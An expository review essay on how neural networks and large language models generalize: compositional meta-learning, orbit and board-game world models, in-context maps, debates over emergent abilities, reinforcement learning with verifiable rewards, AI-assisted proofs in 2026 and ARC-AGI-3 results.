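Suppose a learner is shown that "walk" means WALK, "walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump" means JUMP, and is then given "jump twice". If it has learned that "twice" means "repeat whatever came before", it will answer JUMP JUMP. But the examples also fit other rules. "Twice" could mean "add another WALK", which would give JUMP WALK, or "walk twice" could be a fixed phrase with no bearing on jumping. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks on thousands of such commands, in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The networks mastered the training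 commands but got almost none of the new combinations with "jump" right, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

Five years later, the same researchers got a very different result by changing what a standard neural network practised. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained the network on a long series of small problems, each with a few worked examples of made-up words and then a new combination to interpret. The words changed meaning from one problem to the next, so memorising them was useless. On a similar task, people gave the expected answer about four times in five, and the network did about as well.

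The researchers designed every problem to require combining words, and they included some human-like mistakes in the training answers. The network learned a procedure for inferring word meanings from examples and combining them, without a built-in symbolic module and without being told what any word meant in a new problem. This is a good counterexample to the claim that neural networks can't be systematic. But systematicity didn't emerge here in this report's sense, because it was the target of training. The network also failed when an answer had to be longer than those in its training.

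*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result with colours and animals. After practising on many related tasks, a network could handle combinations missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped than when they were mixed. Children may get comparable, though less orderly, practice whenever they hear a new word in a familiar kind of sentence.

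### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly.

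The researchers then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the strength of that force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already represented gravity should have needed few examples. But after it had received the true forces at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, its predictions for the other points were poor.

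In a larger test, the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time.

That comparison was partly unfair, because the network didn't receive the masses. It could hardly have learned a planet's mass from its orbit, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter. In another test, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on those masses. Its predicted forces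 also led to a nonsensical formula.

### Why the network had no need for Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had designed the network. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so at the start of training it had no information on which positions were close together. Even after training, its map of space was too rough for calculating distances accurately. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors didn't build up when a network predicted many steps ahead.

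These changes produced accurate predictions but still not Newton's law. For that, the researchers had to limit how much of the past the network could see. Newton's law makes a long history unnecessary, because for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-\Delta t} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf{a}$ is its acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are enough to calculate the next one. Someone with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

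Linear probes suggested that the networks relied on either the force or the shape of the ellipse, depending on how many positions they received. With two positions, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit), but the shape of the ellipse only roughly (about 0.9). With a hundred positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

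The failure in the orbit study therefore seems to come mainly from missing knowledge. The network didn't need to represent force to predict orbits, and another method worked better when it was given a long history of positions. Limiting the network to two positions is a general bias that doesn't include a formula for gravity, but the researchers chose it because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also gave every orbit the same sun, which made force depend on position alone. They used probes to look for force and didn't test the networks on new tasks.

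Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from the first half of 2025. Each model received the positions at 450 points along an orbit and the force at 10 of them, and had to estimate the force at the other 440. Most of the estimates were poor. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, so they more likely failed to apply it than never learned it. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the missing numbers were forces, which made the test harder than a physics question.

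### Using the Othello board for something else

The same study found mixed evidence for Othello. Vafa and colleagues randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1 and trained networks on 100 examples. A network that reuses its internal board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The transformer trained on Othello did this no better than one that started from random weights. It was worse than that network at giving different labels to different positions, especially those with the same legal moves, which it hadn't needed to tell apart to predict legal moves.

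Yet when the questions concerned something meaningful about the board, training on Othello helped considerably:

| New question | Transformer without Othello training (%) | Transformer with Othello training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

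The results in the table show that Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. A representation of who owns each square gave little help in guessing the random labels, because those labels had no connection with the contents of the squares, but it is very useful for counting discs. The network had learned something reusable, although its training on legal moves limited what it could be reused for.

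### Forcing illegal moves at chess

A network can also have a reliable skill in familiar situations that breaks down in rare ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks with 86 million weights each to predict chess moves from the moves so far. The networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. Even the higher figure allows some failures, since a network that makes 75 moves in a game would get through

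$$0.9998^{75} \approx 98.5\%$$

of its games without breaking a rule. A much bigger problem is that the average covers only the positions that ordinary games reach.

The researchers therefore had the networks play Black against a program that always moved legally but chose moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. They compared it with a program that moved at random and one that played the legal move the network itself thought most likely. These are the percentages of games in which two of the networks made an illegal move:

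| How White chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Trained on human games, starting after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| The network's favourite | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| To provoke an illegal move | 97.2 | About 39 | 86.4 |

The network trained on human games seemed fairly robust until Balogh and Jelasity started it from positions that people rarely reach. More training data consistently reduced the number of failures, so part of the problem was missing knowledge. But the network also seems to have failed to use knowledge it had. The researchers tested it with a program designed to confuse it about the board. When the program made this network move illegally, a probe of the network's internal activity usually gave a board on which that move was illegal, so the network contained evidence against the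 move.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks. But their probes read only the last layer, where a network may already have finished using the board to choose its move. The edited Othello boards are more direct evidence of whether networks use the board this way. The chess test is also very strict, because one illegal move spoils a whole game, and people playing blindfold chess sometimes lose track of the board too. Still, it shows that high accuracy on typical games doesn't establish that a network has learned the rules. The test used small networks trained only on chess, so it doesn't show how often a large model would fail.

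### Pulleys described in code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. They gave language models code that draws pulley diagrams and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies the force applied to it. For example, a system with a mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight.

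The best model, GPT-4o, was exactly right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values used, though its estimates rose with the true values. The models largely ignored irrelevant details such as ceiling height, but relied heavily on the number of pulleys. That shortcut often works, but the researchers had added pulleys that changed the rope's direction without making the weight easier to lift.

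The models then had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts scattered at random. Four models averaged 80.7%. For the final test, the researchers replaced the scattered parts with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. They could still test only two of the models, and both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3 Opus fell from 92.0% to 46.3%, and GPT-4o fell from 71.3% to 55.3%. Neither model answered consistently when the researchers swapped the left and right diagrams. The higher scores on the earlier test may therefore not show that the models could represent how the parts fitted together.

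The earlier success therefore probably came from detecting disorder. The cause of the later failure is less clear. The models may not have known enough about pulleys, or they may have been unable to reconstruct a diagram from a list of coordinates. A control that described in words what each rope was attached to would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one. The question also contained no hint that one of the systems didn't work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with the same diagrams.

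### One picture, two kinds of network

Some researchers think these failures all come from how training organises knowledge. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if a network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept. If a network did arithmetic one way in calculus and another way in physics, for instance, learning a better method in calculus wouldn't help it with physics. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

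The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Since the activity of every unit can also be displayed as a picture, researchers can see how the network builds up the final image. One of these networks draws a skull, which nobody set out to produce. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variations to develop further, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and gradually added units and connections.

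Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network had mostly separate, reusable parts, while the trained one was disorganised inside. When the researchers varied individual weights, those in the evolved network were much better at changing one meaningful feature of the picture at a time.

This clearly shows that very different representations can produce identical behaviour. But the comparison changed more than the learning algorithm. Visitors to Picbreeder probably preferred pictures with interesting variations, which would favour networks whose features could change separately. The trained network only had to match one picture, so reusable parts gave it no advantage. Ordinary gradient descent can also find a single method that works for all inputs, as it did for modular addition when weight decay favoured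 smaller weights.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent needn't always produce fractured representations, and that evolution can also produce them when it has a fixed target. They hypothesize that large models may have such representations, based on a much simpler case. If the hypothesis is right, a network could have all the knowledge a new task requires and still fail, because that knowledge is tied to the situations in which the network learned it.

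### Learning a map from a prompt

Language models offer a way to study this problem without any new training. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues gave models a long list of words produced by walking at random around a hidden grid. As a model read the list, its internal activity for each word came to reflect the word's place in the grid. Suppose the grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{apple} & \text{pear} & \text{plum} & \text{fig}\\ \text{lime} & \text{peach} & \text{date} & \text{grape}\\ \text{mango} & \text{lemon} & \text{cherry} & \text{berry}\\ \text{olive} & \text{prune} & \text{melon} & \text{banana} \end{pmatrix}$$

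A walk might begin "apple, pear, peach, date, plum". The model never receives the grid itself, but it can infer which words are neighbours from their order.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use such a map. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "apple → plum" and "lime → date", and the model had to supply the word that goes with "olive". The rule is to move two places to the right, so the answer is "melon". Four open models (three Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2) did badly on most versions of this task, with best results of around 40% on a grid of 16 words.

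As a control, which the pulley study lacked, the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt. The open models then did much better, with some scoring above 75%, so they could often learn the rule when they had the map in words. Another experiment also suggested that the models had trouble using the grid they had represented internally. They could usually continue a walk, but they struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in a separate reply, even though their internal activity reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

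Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which can reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. They may therefore have failed partly because they had trouble working out the map, as well as trouble using it.

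### A reply with worked examples

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues replied in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that models could learn from demonstrations to use the map. Each demonstration was a solved problem with its own walk, examples of the rule, question and answer. The words were in different places each time, so a model couldn't copy an answer from one problem to the next. Lepori and colleagues had found little benefit from three demonstrations that kept every word in the same place.

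With up to 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose in models from several companies, including Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Demonstrations based on grids of a different shape helped too. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its reasoning turned off.

The team then examined the open models' internal activations. A probe could recover the grid about equally well with or without demonstrations, so the models hadn't built a better map. But the map had moved to different directions in activation space, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. To test whether the models used the map, the researchers removed the grid information from the activations and, as a control, removed an equally large random part. In all 15 combinations of Qwen3 model and grid, removing the grid information did more harm, beyond the damage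 from the random removal, with 16 demonstrations than with none. The difference was statistically significant in 12.

This is good evidence that demonstrations improve access to a representation the model already has, but much of the rise in accuracy came from a shortcut. In the example with "olive", six examples of the rule use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses another, which leaves only "prune", "melon" and "banana". Because no word appears twice, a model can guess among those three and be right a third of the time without any map. The best open models in the earlier study scored around 40%, barely better than guessing this way.

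Matsutani and colleagues checked for the elimination shortcut by shuffling the walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with a shuffled walk, so most of their improvement must have come from elimination. Shuffling made a much clearer difference to GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. These larger models also chose correctly among the three remaining words more often as the number of demonstrations increased.

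The original failure thus seems to have been mainly a failure of access, at least in the open models, and demonstrations can partly correct it. The original prompt was also somewhat unfair, because it didn't explain that the walk was a map or that the examples referred to it. But Lepori and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 fell short of perfect scores even with strong hints, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. Like Lake and Baroni's network, the models needed practice on many small problems before they combined what they had learned in the required way, and in both experiments the researchers supplied that practice.

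## Skills that appeared in large language models

Lake and Baroni knew what their network was trained on because they designed every problem. Nobody has that kind of control over the training data of a large language model, which includes trillions of words, more than any person could read. The models people use every day therefore provide a great deal of observational evidence but make poor experiments. If a model has a skill, that disproves the claim that networks can never acquire it, but it doesn't by itself show which part of the training produced the skill.

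### Skills that came with prediction

Engineers used to adapt a language model to each new task by training it further. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", it would continue with "maison". As *Emergence* (2025) explains, the model does this without any change to its weights, so nothing it learns outlasts the prompt. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. The skill probably developed because entries in glossaries, tables and lists often follow the pattern of earlier ones, and a network predicts them better if it can pick up the pattern partway through a document.

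*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists analogy among the abilities that researchers have called emergent because nobody explicitly trained models to have them. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must say what "i j k l" becomes. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models of the time got much worse, so part of their skill depended on the familiar order of the letters.

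Models also turned out to solve harder problems when they wrote out the intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can't solve a problem that needs more than that if it has to answer immediately. Writing out the steps lets the model do more calculation and store partial results.

### Whether the skills appeared suddenly

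In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" in a different sense, to mean an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they documented over 100 such abilities. Arithmetic from a few examples appeared at about 13 billion weights and chain-of-thought reasoning at about 100 billion, while smaller models scored close to chance. If skills do arrive this way, nobody can predict from today's models what the next one will be able to do.

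Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then $p^n$:

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step problem | Hundred-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
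| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a model's accuracy per step rose from 0.7 to 0.99, a benchmark that gives credit only for the final answer would show it going from failing almost all ten-step problems to solving most of them. The same model would still fail most hundred-step problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score rises smoothly with scale but the benchmark reports only whether it is above a pass mark. If each tenfold increase in scale adds ten points, three models might score 45, 55 and 65. With a pass mark of 60, the first two would fail and the third would pass.

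When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, many of the jumps became smooth curves, but the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes later work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by their size. They found that some abilities stayed at chance until that error fell to a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". Saxe and colleagues' linear networks also show that learning can follow an S-shaped curve however one scores it.

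Error, the measure Du and colleagues use, is more useful than size because a small model can reach a low error if it is trained well enough. The old size thresholds have not held up. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a model with 4 billion weights that solves 71% of a standard set of competition problems. Reasoning in steps was once thought to require 100 billion weights. The thresholds people saw in 2022 came partly from how researchers scored the models and partly from how companies trained them at the time. Neither side of the dispute doubted that the models had learned the abilities.

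### Rewarding only the answer

The calculation with $p^n$ assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. If a model that is right on 90% of steps corrected half of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 95%, and its success rate on ten-step problems would rise from 35% to 60%. Language models became much better at correcting their mistakes after companies began training them with rewards for correct answers.

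Earlier reinforcement learning for language models depended on people's preferences between responses. In mathematics and programming, software can check the result, so people don't have to judge each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls rewards based on such checks "verifiable rewards" and lists them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models from 2024.

The best-known open example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. As *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes, its designers gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. They didn't grade the reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

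$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $A = -0.58$. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. No one labels which sentences helped, but if attempts that include a check succeed more often, checking becomes more common.

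DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began writing longer solutions in which it checked its work and went back when something failed. Training rewarded correct answers rather than these methods, so the model learned the methods without their being designed in.

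### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Under this formula, if all eight attempts fail, every $r_i$ equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. It has to succeed occasionally before training can make success more common. This led some researchers to argue that reinforcement learning mostly selects abilities that the original "base" model already has.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning when both had enough tries at each problem. Other researchers found that base models could backtrack and check their own work, which they had presumably learned from text in which people correct themselves.

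Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what the training adds. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and tested both on 120 AIME problems. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers, without changing its weights:

| Who chose the tokens | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
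| The same, using its own favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.74 |
| Base model, but with the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.44 |
| Trained model alone | 19.32 |

The two models' top choices for the next token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions recovered 90.5% of the improvement. A method that made the base model favour its own more probable responses did not consistently improve results on these problems, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices.

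Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the base model could already carry out most of the steps. But the combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so even 4% amounts to about 250 borrowed choices in each, and every one could change what the base model wrote afterwards. Making those choices well is also a skill. The opening word "Alright", by contrast, seems to have cued a style of solution that was already in the base model's training data, since the researchers cite work that traces such cues to the data models are trained on.

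The trained model also lost some variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. This fits the view that reinforcement learning makes a model rely on a few of the methods it already has.

For long problems, though, selecting is hard to distinguish from creating. Suppose a proof requires 50 good decisions in a row and a base model makes each with probability 0.5. It would find the proof about once in a thousand trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the probability to 0.95, it would succeed about once in 13. Training would have given the model a useful ability to prove the theorem, even though the base model could already make each decision. Zhang and colleagues studied small models and school competitions, so their results provide little evidence about how far repeated selection can improve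 a much larger model.

### Research mathematics in late 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe how the announcement set off a debate about how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines.

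People supplied ideas for some of the related work. At about the same time, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with significant help from AI, that several fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician in the field, traces their strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow amplify. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published proofs for fluids with no outside force, the one for the Euler equations jointly with Matei Coiculescu. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes heavy use of AI in both.

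On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the complete proof passed four checks. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines. The result is new but depends on earlier mathematics, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof includes a census of the published theorems it uses.

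A set of results that OpenAI released in October is better evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician's guidance. Its unreleased model resolved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give further details:

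- OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.
- It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.
- Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most were general proofs.
- The average result took about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription.
- OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14.

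The model can't have memorized these proofs, because nobody had written them before. They are even stronger evidence than the Olympiad medals against the prediction that networks need a built-in way to manipulate symbols. Lean is a hand-built symbolic system, but it only checks the proofs, and the model chooses which ones to try.

### Games without instructions

Models' training text contains much more about mathematics than about a newly invented game. ARC-AGI, a series of tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, therefore uses unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, which is a kind of analogy. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games assume only core knowledge, such as what an object is.

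In May 2026, two of the best models available scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first ARC-AGI-3 column below shows the best score that ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists for each model, and the second shows the score under its standard conditions. Two of the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* that also gives Gemini's standard score.

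| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, best (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.72 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3 | 97.46 | 49.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0 | 99.95 | 62.7 |

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from memory. Under the standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's setup, software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these two features had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The features contain no information about the games, but without them the model keeps losing its earlier reasoning, so its score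 understates its ability.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model with about 500 members of the public who had played the games. With the extra memory, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. So although its training required far more data than a person's education, it then learned new games from less experience than people did. The comparison slightly favors the model, because ARC Prize paid people for their time and for finishing games, but not for using fewer actions.

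GPT-6 Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and others record rules and plans in a similar form. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The notes do support the claim that such models are useful, but they count against the further claim that engineers have to build them in, since GPT-6 Astra wrote its own. Marcus also asks how robust the ability is, and scores for short games with fixed rules can't establish that.

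For comparison, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for rules using hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It uses almost no computing power, but the best learned systems score far higher, which is broadly consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

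Design still matters in the learned systems. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scores of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 with an open language model on limited hardware. The agents tested ideas about each game in short bursts and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many design and training choices, not from any single component.

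Training on similar games could also explain the jump from below 1% to 100% in about six months. Some of the games are public, so companies could have done this. If they did, they were partly training their models to learn unfamiliar games, as DeepMind did with AdA.

### How much people supplied

Nobody programmed these models with a procedure for proving theorems or exploring games, but people supplied a great deal else. The training text contains centuries of finished reasoning, including proofs, arguments, and passages where writers notice their own mistakes. The architecture lets the model use everything earlier in the prompt when it processes each token, which makes learning from examples much easier. Engineers chose which problems to reward the models for solving and provided tools such as proof checkers and memory.

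The training text matters most because it contains so much of the content. A model that learns to check its work from human examples has still learned the skill, although the examples showed it how. The rewards probably explain why progress has been so fast in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers software can check. Marcus expects models to do worse on open-ended real-world tasks.

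Researchers could separate some of these contributions by using a method from the studies of grammar. They could remove every passage in which a writer backtracks or checks a result, train a base model on the rest, and then reward the model for correct answers. If self-checking still appeared, the reward would be enough to produce it, and if not, the models probably learned it from people's writing.

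### Whether models only pass on culture

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks people misunderstand large models. In 2023, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued that the models are cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have discovered. Children also experiment and revise their beliefs about the world to fit what they find.

The three researchers illustrated the difference with a problem about tools. Someone needs to draw a circle but has no compass, and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults made this kind of choice better than most language models available then. Gopnik (2026) returns to the subject in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, with stories about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone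 soup. In the old tale, a visitor claims to make soup from a stone, and the villagers add all the ingredients.

The soup is a fair comparison for the training text, the rewards and the tools. But a library can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proofs of autumn 2026 were not already in the culture. Human mathematicians also learn most of their methods from other people, and nobody concludes that they only transmit culture. Some of the information these models get is also not cultural. A proof checker rejects a false step whatever people have written about it, and a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game has to try things and see what happens.

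Gopnik's argument is stronger as a claim about how models learn. Children learn from far less language than models do, choose much of their own experience, and keep what they learn, whereas a model does not keep what it learns from its prompt. Current models are therefore poor evidence about how children acquire their first concepts, though they are good evidence that a general learner can go beyond what it inherited.

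### Advanced skills without the basics

Several studies have found that models that accept pictures or video do worse on abilities children develop early than on ones they develop later. In 2025, Yijiang Li and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 230 models on 12 abilities from developmental psychology, such as object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Increasing model size also improved the early abilities less than the later ones, or not at all.

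*Pixels to Principles* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and several open models barely exceeded chance on GRASP and IntPhys 2, the tests of everyday physics described earlier. Inside some of the models, the part that processes images often kept the relevant information, depending on the difficulty of the task, but the language model failed to use it. This unused information resembles the inert maps that Lepori and colleagues found. It suggests that connecting the two parts better might help more than adding a concept of an object. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) also reaches a negative conclusion.

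Nativists can reasonably say that these models lack the foundation infants start with, but abstract thought doesn't seem to require it, since the models became good at mathematics anyway. A more likely reason their skills differ from infants' is that people write down their mathematics but rarely mention that a cup still exists when it is behind a box.

The physics tests in *Pixels to Principles* used models from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for today's best models. Success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that current models can find objects in simple two-dimensional games and work out how they behave, but not that they would notice a ball vanishing behind a screen in a realistic video. Testing GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 on the private IntPhys 2 videos would show whether the gap remains.
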